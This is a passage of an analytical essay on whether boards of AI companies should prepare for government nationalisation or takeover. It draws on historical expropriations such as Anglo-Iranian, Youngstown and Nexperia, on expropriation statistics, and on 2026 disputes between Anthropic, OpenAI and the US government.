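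Shareholders who spread their savings across many companies have less reason to worry about any one of them. If an investor has 1% of their savings in the imaginary company and it loses 70% of its value, they lose 0.7% of their savings and are unlikely to write to the board about it. But diversification doesn't reduce the average loss, so such an investor should still want the company to spend $10 million on precautions that would save $50 million on average. Diversification also protects investors less if the government nationalises several AI companies at once.

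Limited liability means that shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares. It doesn't reduce the $70 billion loss in the example, because that loss is a fall in the value of those shares. It matters more for harm to other people. If customers left after a takeover and the company couldn't pay for the computing it had ordered, its suppliers would bear much of the cost. Limited liability could therefore make shareholders careless about suppliers or the public, but it doesn't explain well why they would be careless about their own investment.

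### Whether ignoring nationalisation is rational

Boards have a reasonable case for ignoring nationalisation. They cannot stop Congress from passing a law, and the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for what it took. Directors meet only a few times a year and could spend that time on the data centre, where their decisions might make a difference.

How well this argument works depends on the compensation. Let p be the yearly chance of nationalisation, V the value of the company and c the share of that value that the government pays. The owners' expected yearly loss is:

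p × V × (1 − c)

For the $100 billion company with a 5% yearly chance of nationalisation, this gives:

| Compensation | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of value | $0 | $0 |
| 70% of value | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 30% of value | $70 billion | $3.5 billion |

If shareholders would be fully compensated, they have no financial loss to insure against, so the financial argument for ignoring nationalisation is sound. At 70% compensation, the expected loss already exceeds the $1.2 billion from the delayed data centre.

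Full compensation is also hard to define. If months of threats had halved the share price, payment at the latest price would cover only half of the shares' earlier value. A court might disregard the fall, but the company would have to show that the threatened takeover had caused it.

The claim that the board can do nothing is weaker, because directors can prepare for an event they cannot prevent. An independent valuation made before any threat, or early advice from constitutional lawyers, might raise the compensation. Each additional percentage point would be worth $1 billion in a takeover. That averages $50 million a year if the yearly chance of a takeover is 5%, and $10 million if it is only 1%, which could still pay for a lot of legal advice. Some of this preparation would also be useful in more likely disputes over government orders or minority stakes.

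Doing nothing would still be rational if no precaution had any effect, but a board could hardly know that without discussing the subject.

Government compensation cannot make up for some losses. After a takeover, officials could drop Anthropic's contractual limits on how the government may use Claude. The OpenAI Foundation would receive money for its shares but lose its power to choose the company's directors. If the imaginary company's board considered losing its mission as bad as losing $20 billion, the expected yearly loss would rise by $1 billion in every row of the table, including the first. The $20 billion is invented, and a real board would have to choose its own figure.

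That figure could be low, or even negative. A government might keep or strengthen a company's safety commitments, and a director who thinks competition between private companies is making AI more dangerous might welcome public ownership. Directors of a public benefit corporation who hold that view could reasonably decide not to resist a takeover, but they would still have reason to negotiate which commitments the new owner had to keep.

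## Earlier government takeovers and what the companies expected

Four well-documented cases, from Iran, the United States and the Netherlands, can help directors prepare for a takeover by showing how much warning other companies had and what they did with it. Only the Iranian case was a nationalisation, and the government took the company's assets in Iran rather than the company itself.

| Case | What the government gained | How fast | What happened next |
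|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, 1951 | Ownership of the company's assets in Iran | About five months from the law to the departure of the British staff | The company never regained sole control |
| US steel mills, 1952 | Operational control | Hours | The Supreme Court ended the seizure after eight weeks |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Operational control and the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock | A weekend | Both were still under government control in 2026 |
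| Nexperia, 2025 | A veto over major decisions | At once | The minister suspended the order after seven weeks, but the owner did not get its company back |

### Anglo-Iranian kept its terms and moved its money

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, pumped oil in southern Iran and refined it at Abadan. The British government owned 51% of the company. *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51* (1962), a secret report by the Foreign Office historian Rohan Butler, describes the refinery as Britain's greatest single overseas investment.

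Under a 1933 agreement, the company paid Iran a fixed sum per ton of oil plus a fifth of its dividends above a certain level. When profits soared after the Second World War, most of the gain went elsewhere. Abdelrehim and Toms (2017), in *The obsolescing bargain model and oil*, worked out from the company's accounts who received the profits:

| Year | Iranian government | British government (tax and dividends) | Other shareholders | Total |
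|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | £5.6 million (41%) | £5.0 million (36%) | £3.2 million (23%) | £13.8 million |
| 1948 | £9.2 million (17%) | £35.0 million (64%) | £10.9 million (20%) | £55.1 million |
| 1950 | £16.0 million (19%) | £53.9 million (64%) | £13.7 million (16%) | £83.6 million |

The company could point out that its payments to Iran had almost tripled in five years, but Iranian politicians could reply that their country's share had more than halved.

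Warnings came as early as 1946, when the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, urged a reform of the company's relations with Iran. The contents page of *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51* lists an Iranian oil law of 1947 as "a potential threat". The law required the government to seek better terms. Iran then hired a French law professor, Gilbert Gidel, to set out its complaints. It also asked to inspect the company's books, but the company refused. Iran's finance minister proposed splitting the profits equally, as Venezuela had arranged with its oil companies in 1948. American officials also warned the British that the quarrel could endanger Europe's oil supply, according to Time's *Iran Troubled Oil*.

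*The Oil Issue in Iran* (UNC Press Blog, 2023) reports that the company's leaders thought their record in Iran was sound and saw little reason to meet these demands. It also describes the chairman, Sir William Fraser, as condescending towards Iranians. Experience may have misled the leaders too. Iran had cancelled the company's previous agreement in 1932, Britain had reacted firmly, and the two sides had settled on new terms within months. Anyone who remembered that dispute could reasonably have expected a new threat to be resolved the same way.

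The company was willing to make some concessions, but British policy made larger ones harder. In 1948 it offered Iran extra payments to make up for British limits on dividends, and in July 1949 both sides signed a new agreement, according to The Annual Register for 1951. Iran's parliament never ratified it. The British government pressed the company to be more generous, but it also took most of the growth in profits in tax, and the Chancellor told the company not to raise its dividend. An equal split of profits would also have cost Anglo-Iranian more than an American company, because British law gave no credit for tax paid abroad.

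The company did prepare in one respect, by shifting its capital spending away from Iran. Iran's share fell from 45% in 1946 to 24% in 1950 as the company expanded in Kuwait, Iraq and Britain. Abdelrehim and Toms see this as a way of reducing its dependence on Iran, though the new oil in Kuwait would have attracted investment anyway. The shift meant the company would lose less in a nationalisation, but it also gave Iranians another reason to want one. One of Gidel's complaints was that the company was investing profits from Iran in other countries.

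In December 1950 Aramco, an American-owned company, agreed to share its profits equally with Saudi Arabia, which made Iran's 1949 terms look even worse. In February 1951 a British minister still told Parliament that the British company's existing concession in Iran was valid, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 February 1951 vol 484 cc1261-2* (1951). Iran's parliament voted for nationalisation in March, days after an assassin killed the prime minister, and passed the detailed law around the start of May. On 27 September the new managers gave the remaining British staff a week to leave, in notices reproduced in *Text of Premier Mossadegh’s Order (Sept. 1951)*.

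An equal split in 1950 would have given Iran at most £26 million more than it received. Nobody can know whether offering this in 1948 would have prevented the nationalisation, because many Iranians wanted control of the industry as well as money. The value of the company's investments elsewhere is clearer. It raised output at its other refineries, according to the introduction to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*, and generated £83 million from its operations in 1951, compared with £94 million in 1950. Part of the 1951 figure came from Iranian oil sold before the shutdown.

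Anglo-Iranian's leaders saw the danger and paid to limit the damage, but they would not pay enough to make nationalisation less likely. An AI company's board could make the same choice by hiring constitutional lawyers while refusing to discuss the government's complaints.

### The steel companies won in court and still had a strike

In April 1952, during the Korean War, 560,000 steelworkers were about to strike for higher wages. Hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills of U.S. Steel and other large producers. The companies' managers kept running the mills, now on the government's behalf.

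The companies had reason to expect the seizure. The wage dispute had gone on for months, and Truman had seized coal mines in 1946 and railways in 1946 and 1950. Their lawyers went to a judge the same evening, which suggests that they had thought about a seizure beforehand, although it doesn't show what the directors had discussed.

A district judge ruled against the government three weeks later. An appeals court put that ruling on hold, and the Supreme Court heard the case, Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, in mid-May. On 2 June it decided six to three that the president could not seize private property without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

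Courts usually decide such cases using the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has taken no position, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Jackson put Truman in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947.

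The companies' preparation seems to have worked, since few lawsuits of this size reach the Supreme Court within weeks. But winning the case did not settle the dispute that had caused the seizure. The workers walked out when the owners got their mills back, stayed out for 53 days, and returned on essentially the terms their union had proposed four months earlier. An AI company that won a similar case would also still face a government that wanted something from it.

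### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a weekend

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and sell them on to investors. Congress created both companies, but by 2008 they belonged to private shareholders. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress later set up to investigate the crash, calculated that at the end of 2007 they had only about $1 of capital to absorb losses for every $75 of mortgages they owned or guaranteed.

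On 30 July 2008 President Bush signed a law that created a stronger regulator for the two companies and let the Treasury put money into them. The regulator could place either company in conservatorship, taking over the powers of its directors and managers while the shareholders kept their shares. The law also protected directors from shareholder lawsuits if they consented to conservatorship in good faith, which gave them a personal reason to agree.

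Official statements that month were more reassuring than the law. The regulator said the companies were adequately capitalised. The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, told senators that if markets knew the government had the power to step in, it might never have to do so. The government used that power 38 days after the law was signed. Officials met the two chief executives on Friday 5 September, both boards consented on Saturday, and the regulator announced the conservatorships on Sunday. The boards had little choice, because officials had made clear that they would go ahead without their consent.

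The chief executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both lost their jobs. The Treasury received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock for almost nothing. In 2012 it changed the terms to collect nearly all of the companies' profits, and in 2021 the Supreme Court rejected shareholders' argument that the regulator had exceeded its legal powers by agreeing to the change. The two companies eventually paid the Treasury more than it had put in, but the conservatorships have no end date and were still in place 18 years after they began.

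By that Friday, better planning could at most have improved the terms, perhaps by adding a date or a test for handing the companies back. Raising more capital earlier might have made a takeover unnecessary, though it would have reduced profits during the housing boom. By the time the boards had specific warnings, in the form of a new law and falling share prices, the useful precautions had become very expensive.

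### Nexperia's owner lost control to a court

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's major decisions. The Act was passed in 1952 to secure essential supplies in an emergency. The minister said there were serious problems with how the company was run and that Europe could lose important technology.

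Wingtech had several years' warning that Western governments distrusted its ownership of Nexperia. Britain made Nexperia sell a Welsh chip factory in 2022, and the United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials told their Dutch counterparts that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would probably have to leave for the company to escape the restrictions. But a director listing the ways Wingtech could lose Nexperia might easily have missed a 73-year-old supply law.

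The day after the minister's order, Nexperia's own European executives asked a court in Amsterdam to remove Zhang. The court suspended him and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under the management of an outsider. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers began to run short of chips, and on 19 November the minister suspended the order.

Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia when the order was suspended, because the court's measures stayed in force. In November 2026 the same court let the officials it had appointed look for investors to buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The court also ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them, with fines of up to €300 million if it does. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce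 its ownership. Wingtech says they proposed leaving it with the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest. It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The company has in effect split in two. The officials say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, so Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, a little over $1 billion, from Nexperia and other defendants, according to *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (China Daily, 2026). *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported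 that Wingtech's shares had fallen by more than 70% between January and mid-November 2026, though the company had other troubles.

Wingtech might have kept more control by appointing a chief executive whom Western governments trusted, or by resolving its dispute with Nexperia's European managers before officials got involved. Either step would have meant voluntarily giving up some power. The Dutch government also seems to have prepared badly, because it apparently did not expect China to retaliate so effectively. Its order helped to cause the kind of shortage that the 1952 law was meant to prevent.

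### How often governments have taken foreign companies

Four cases can't show how common takeovers are. The best counts cover foreign companies in developing countries, and most build on a database started by Stephen Kobrin, an American management professor. The database counts "acts" of expropriation. An act is the forced transfer of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country and one year, so it can cover one mine or a dozen.

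The database records 598 acts in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985, or about 0.3 per country per year. More than 300 governments held power in those countries during the period, and 28 of them carried out 374 of the acts, or about 13 each. The others averaged fewer than one each. A company that used the overall average would have greatly overestimated the risk under most governments and greatly underestimated it under a few.

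Mining and oil companies were the most exposed, and governments tended to act when mineral prices were high. A common explanation is the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company invests, it can demand good terms because it can still go elsewhere. Once it has paid for the wells and the refinery, it can't take them away, and the government can demand more. Kobrin (2009), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, describes strong evidence for this pattern in mining and oil. Kobrin did not find the same built-in loss of bargaining power in manufacturing, where companies keep bringing in new technology that the host country wants.

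Political risk consultants have often based their forecasts on signs of instability, such as riots and coups. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor tried to reproduce an influential result by David Jodice that linked expropriation to internal war in 50 countries. With the published data, internal war explained at most 6.5% of the variation in expropriation between countries, and 2% or less in most versions of the analysis. In 35 of the 50 countries, internal conflict had declined by the time of the expropriations. Unstable export earnings predicted expropriation better than internal war did.

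However, economic trouble doesn't always make a takeover more likely. In data for 1971 to 2006, governments in a financial crisis expropriated less, perhaps because they needed foreign lenders, such as the International Monetary Fund, and feared driving them away. Falling export income, by contrast, might tempt a government to seize a mine.

Minor also describes managers who discussed a takeover before it happened. At a meeting of the local Economics Club in December 1968, officials of several copper companies in Zambia considered a paper on how a takeover might work. They asked technical questions and did not object to the idea. Eight months later President Kenneth Kaunda invited the companies to sell 51% of their shares to the state. The managers could therefore imagine the event, but we can't tell from their discussion whether their boards did anything about it.

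By the early 1990s, a quiet decade had persuaded even some specialists that the risk of expropriation was nearly over. Minor's *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* predicted few new cases, because governments were selling state companies and had learned how hard they were to run. The number of expropriations then rose from the mid-1990s, although it stayed well below its level in the 1970s.

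### Threats that came to nothing

All four companies had warnings, but this pattern arises partly because historians study companies that lost control and then search their files for warnings. FCDO Historians' *What the Butler saw* (2022) describes Butler's report on Abadan as forensic and critical, but Butler wrote it eleven years after the event and could pick out the memos that had proved right. In 1950 those memos were among many others about dangers that never materialised.

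Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more predictable. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree experiments, had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how the war ended found that ending more predictable than those who were not told did.

Many companies have faced serious threats of nationalisation and stayed private. In 1949 Britain's Labour Party planned to nationalise sugar refining. The refiner Tate & Lyle campaigned against the plan with a cartoon sugar lump called Mr Cube, printed on its packets, and the government never went ahead. In early 2009 economists and politicians openly discussed nationalising the largest American banks. The US government took a stake of about a third in Citigroup and left Bank of America in private hands. A history of nationalisation would probably leave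 out all three companies.

An invented example shows why this matters. Of 1,000 companies, 20 are later nationalised, and 18 of those had received public threats. A researcher who studies only the 20 finds that 90% had a warning and concludes that their boards should have known. But suppose that 98 of the other 980 companies, or 10%, had received similar threats. The chance that a threatened company is nationalised is then:

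18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

Five out of six threatened companies stay private, so a board that expects its company to stay private will usually be right. But a threat raises the risk of nationalisation from 2% to 16%, which should justify some preparation. Nobody has counted real threats in this way, so the true risk after a threat could be much higher or lower.

The four takeovers don't prove that the boards misjudged the odds, but their histories are better evidence of what the companies did. Anglo-Iranian's refusal to open its books and Fannie Mae's thin capital were choices open to criticism at the time, whether or not a takeover followed.

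### What carries over to American AI companies

The expropriation counts are a poor base rate for OpenAI or Anthropic because they cover foreign companies in poorer countries, many of them newly independent and determined to end foreign control of their resources. Wingtech and Anglo-Iranian were also foreign owners, and distrust of foreigners was a large part of both disputes. An American AI company's staff and shareholders can lobby Congress as citizens, and the Constitution entitles its owners to compensation. The Youngstown ruling also protects the company unless Congress has authorised the takeover.

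Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are closer to AI companies in some ways, because they were large American companies that officials thought were too important to fail. But Congress had created them, and a federal regulator already had the legal power to take them over. No regulator has that power over AI companies. A bill to grant it would be among the clearest warnings a board could get, especially if the bill protected directors who consented to a takeover.

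The comparison would be much closer if an AI company needed a government rescue, because its directors might get only a weekend to accept the terms. Holding more cash or signing shorter contracts for computing would reduce the risk of needing a rescue, but would also slow the company's growth.

Senator Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the major AI companies rests on a complaint similar to the one Anglo-Iranian's profits provoked, that a few owners are collecting gains that belong to the public. An AI company could pay a lot of tax and still face this complaint if its profits grew faster than its tax payments. The obsolescing bargain may apply too, because data centres are as hard to move as refineries. But the government would want the company's next model as well as its current one, which gives the company some of the bargaining power that Kobrin found in manufacturers.

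The Nexperia case shows that officials may use an old law written for another purpose. The Defense Production Act is two years older than the Dutch law, and its use over AI is just as untested. A board could ask its lawyers to list every emergency power that might apply to the company, including those no government has used for decades. It could also ask which of its own executives might side with the government. At an AI company, some senior researchers might believe that the state should be in charge.

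A ruling like the one in the steel case would protect an AI company less than it protected the steel companies, because an AI model is easier to copy than a steel mill. The Supreme Court could return the mills after eight weeks in much the same condition. If officials controlled an AI company for eight weeks, they could copy its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. A court could order them to delete the copies, but the company would have trouble checking that they had. Its lawyers would therefore need to ask a judge on the first night of a takeover to forbid copying, and they could draft that request in advance.

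## What AI companies faced, said and disclosed in 2026

American AI companies received warnings of their own in 2026. The US government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model, blacklisted the company and later restricted two of its newest products. Politicians also discussed the government taking shares in the whole industry.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Deadline for Anthropic to lift its limits on military use | Threat of a government order or a blacklisting |
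| Late February and March | Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designates the company a supply-chain risk | Blacklisting |
| 2 June | Trump asks AI companies to submit advanced models for review before release | Voluntary review |
| 2 June | Senator Sanders announces a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies | Ownership of half the shares |
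| 5 June | Trump says the government may take stakes in AI companies | Stake of unspecified size |
| 12 June | Anthropic takes two models offline because of export restrictions | Government order |
| 2 July | News reports say OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that leading AI companies give the government 5% | Minority stake |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defense Department officials wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, without Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that they gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, they might cancel its $200 million contract or designate it a "supply-chain risk", which would effectively stop any company that did business with the military from using Anthropic's technology.

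Officials threatened both to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. The two threats conflicted, because an order to supply Claude would have treated it as essential to the military, while the designation treated it as too dangerous for the military's suppliers to use. The government chose the designation, so a board that had prepared only for the order would have had its lawyers ready for the wrong case.

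Defense Secretary Hegseth first announced the designation in very broad terms. Mowshowitz, a blogger who sides firmly with Anthropic in this dispute, thought it would have been "corporate murder" if officials had applied it as written. The formal notice was much narrower. He considered the notice illegal but didn't expect it to be very disruptive.

Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Anthropic's investors disagreed about how much harm the dispute could do. The contract was worth about 1% of the company's annual revenue, which was then about $20 billion, and one fund manager expected no real damage because it was "really just one contract". But the designation also threatened sales to other customers. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that also supplied the military, a strict reading of the designation would have put $4 billion a year at risk, 20 times the value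 of the contract. A list of risks with an entry for "loss of the Pentagon contract" would have left out most of that potential loss.

The relaxed investors may still have been right. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion. The company was valued at almost $1 trillion in June and sought a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion in November. The blacklisting clearly didn't cripple the company, though it might have grown even faster without the dispute.

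Two courts have reached different conclusions about whether the blacklisting was lawful, but they were considering parallel designations under different laws (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

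The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that keeps updating the models it sells has this ability, so OpenAI's directors have reason to study the ruling even though their company was not a party to the case.

### An export order that stopped sales at home

On 12 June Anthropic said it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. The company disabled the models for every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The order therefore stopped sales within the United States, even though export law gives officials no general power over them. Officials later lifted the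 restrictions, and Anthropic restored access.

The order seems to have started with Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, describes media reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to reveal weaknesses in software by rephrasing a question. Amazon took this finding to the White House, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic first. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, but it also sells competing models. It may have been worried about security, or it may have been willing to cause trouble for a competitor.

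Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said that rival models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter arguing that any model built to write secure code would have this ability. None of this prevented the shutdown, so a company may have to cope with an order for days or weeks even if it can show that the order is mistaken.

A director listing ways a company could lose control of a product might not have thought of a report from a shareholder, just as Wingtech's directors might not have expected Nexperia's executives to go to court. It would have been easier to prepare for the order itself. Anthropic switched off the models for everyone, which suggests that it had no quick way to identify foreign users. But any company would find it difficult to check the nationality of every employee at every business customer, and Anthropic may have decided that such a system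 would cost too much to build.

The order also came ten days after Trump asked AI companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review. A board that used that request to predict government policy would have expected a much milder measure.

Within days of the order, David Linthicum, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, argued that investors in AI companies should have seen government intervention coming. By then, it was easy to call the intervention predictable. However, Linthicum also made the checkable prediction that Anthropic and the government would make up within 48 hours and quarrel again six weeks later.

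### Half the shares, or a twentieth

Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares. The shares would go into a public fund, which would give ordinary Americans voting rights, seats on the companies' boards and a share of the profits.

Altman had been discussing a milder version for months. Lichtenberg reports that Altman privately suggested government stakes to officials well before Sanders announced the bill, and published a proposal for a public wealth fund in April. Altman later spoke to Sanders about how their ideas overlapped. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a July Financial Times report that Altman had suggested leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a public wealth fund. Anthropic was "sitting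 it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought, 5% of the company would be worth $70 billion and half would be worth $700 billion. Offering 5% early might therefore be a cheap way to prevent a much larger demand. Anglo-Iranian refused to make this kind of concession until it was too late. A government that owned shares would also lose money if it damaged the company.

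The offer could also backfire. Once companies had accepted that the public was entitled to 5%, Sanders could argue that only the size of the share was left to settle. The government could press its demands at shareholder meetings as well. Altman's plan would apply even to companies that had not volunteered, so it could cost Anthropic as much as OpenAI.

Whatever the motive, OpenAI's chief executive had almost certainly thought about government ownership. The reports don't show whether OpenAI's board approved the idea or compared the 5% offer with the alternatives, or whether the company had a plan for a government that wanted control rather than money.

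### The arguments for and against public ownership

Trump's case for stakes was mainly about money and popularity. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, describes Trump's argument that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success. Sanders also wants people to share in the profits, but the bill would give the public some control as well, through voting rights and board seats.

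Lichtenberg questions how much profit there would be to share. OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, so buying a stake might be closer to a bailout than an investment. This objection is weaker against Sanders's plan, because a fund that paid nothing for its shares could not lose money on them. But taxpayers might feel more pressure to rescue a company that ran short of cash if they partly owned it.

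In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalisation on the grounds of AI's danger rather than its profits. Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says society can't leave it to oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. If the comparison is right, a minority government stake wouldn't solve the problem, because private owners would still decide what to build.

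David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, fears that public ownership would give the government too much power. He wrote in response to Sanders's bill that nationalisation would speed up the "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He warned that the United States could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style system for scoring citizens' behaviour.

Ackerman and Sacks both worry about a small group controlling a powerful technology, but they disagree about which group is more dangerous. The Pentagon dispute supports Sacks in one way. Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance, which would have been much harder if the government had owned it.

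But private ownership may protect the public less than this suggests. By mid-June the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would use several suppliers. If those suppliers accept terms that Anthropic rejected, Anthropic's refusal upholds its principles but doesn't change what the government can do. Someone on Ackerman's side could also argue that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. That argument depends on elections and courts continuing to restrain the government, and Sacks worries that they may not.

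AI companies have helped make the case for public control. Porcaro points out that they have spent years warning the public that their work is dangerous and that nobody should trust them to manage it alone. A government could quote those warnings to justify a takeover. Directors can hardly ask executives to stop giving warnings they believe, but they can consider in advance how an official might use them.

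### What executives said about the risk

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military and other customers. In early June he complained on TBPN, a technology talk show, that too many people in the industry were relaxed about nationalisation. He imitated them: "It can't happen. America would never do that." He had been phoning the heads of large companies for six months to tell them "we're going to be nationalized".

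This is some of the most direct public evidence that industry leaders dismissed the danger. If Karp's account is right, some of them had heard the warning by December 2025, two months before the Pentagon's deadline. Their mistake, if they made one, would then have been to underestimate the probability of nationalisation rather than to overlook it.

However, the evidence is second-hand. Karp didn't name the people or say what they had replied, and executives who sound relaxed on the phone may have lawyers working on the problem. Karp also wanted the executives to change their behaviour. Companies were blaming AI for layoffs, sometimes to raise their share prices, and Karp thought this was driving the public towards Sanders. Karp therefore had a reason to exaggerate both the danger and other people's complacency.

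Karp and Sacks also used the word "nationalisation" loosely. Sacks applied it to a bill that would take exactly half of each company's stock, and Karp didn't define it. An executive who told Karp that nationalisation couldn't happen may have been ruling out only a full purchase by the government.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training, among other measures. Altman and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), but that does not imply support for public ownership. Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

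Anthropic's chief executive has therefore thought about government orders. But the public proposal is for orders that follow agreed rules and apply to every leading company, whereas officials aimed the 2026 orders at Anthropic alone. A board could support the proposal and still need a separate plan for an order it considered unfair.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first publish a prospectus, which includes a section on the risks to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The company published a full version on 26 October.

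Risks fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But Meta went public in 2012, and the risk section in the prospectus of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400 words. The extra length may therefore reflect current legal practice as much as Anthropic's unusual worries.

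Anthropic cited the blacklisting and the June order as examples of what might happen again. It warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the blacklisting, and that changes in the government's view of the company could affect its sales to agencies. Its opinions on AI safety could also lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for staff, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy despite these risks.

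Published accounts disagree about whether Anthropic also warned of nationalisation. Nolan discusses the company's political risks under the heading "A fight with the Pentagon and possible nationalization". Two weeks later Porcaro wrote that the prospectus may be missing the risk that the government would try to seize control. Both could be right if Anthropic mentioned nationalisation in general terms but not a seizure of the special stock that controls its board. Nolan's heading is a journalist's summary, so it doesn't show how specific the company's warning was.

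Even a clear warning would be weak evidence that the board was worried. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, while the company loses almost nothing by adding a paragraph. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, called such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate, although some parts matter a great deal.

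An invented example shows how little a warning might reveal. Suppose that half of all AI companies' boards take nationalisation seriously. Of these companies, 95% mention it in their prospectuses, and so do 80% of the others, because their lawyers insist. The chance that a company with the warning has a worried board is then:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

That is barely higher than the 50% we started with. For a company that left the warning out, the chance would be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. We would therefore learn much more from an omission than from a warning, so it matters whether Porcaro's suspicion is right.

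Comparing how companies describe nationalisation could help show whether the wording reflects lawyers' habits or directors' concerns. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that Wilson Sonsini worked on Anthropic's share sale, and Cooley and Wachtell on OpenAI's. If both companies described nationalisation in nearly the same words, standard legal practice would be a likely explanation. Specific details, such as which laws the government might use, would suggest that someone at the company had thought about the danger.

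The prospectus is better evidence that Anthropic's directors knew about the risk of further government orders than that they worried about it. Most of a company's directors have to sign its prospectus, and investors can sue them over false statements unless they made reasonable checks. Anthropic's directors therefore almost certainly knew about the risk by late October. But the government had already blacklisted the company and restricted its models by then, so the prospectus is very weak evidence of what the directors had considered before February.

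The June draft could be more revealing, because Anthropic submitted it 11 days before it took the two models offline. The SEC normally requires companies to publish their confidential drafts before they start marketing the shares. If this first draft included a warning about export controls on a particular model, the company had thought of the danger in advance. If the warning appeared only in later drafts, Anthropic may have added it in response to events.

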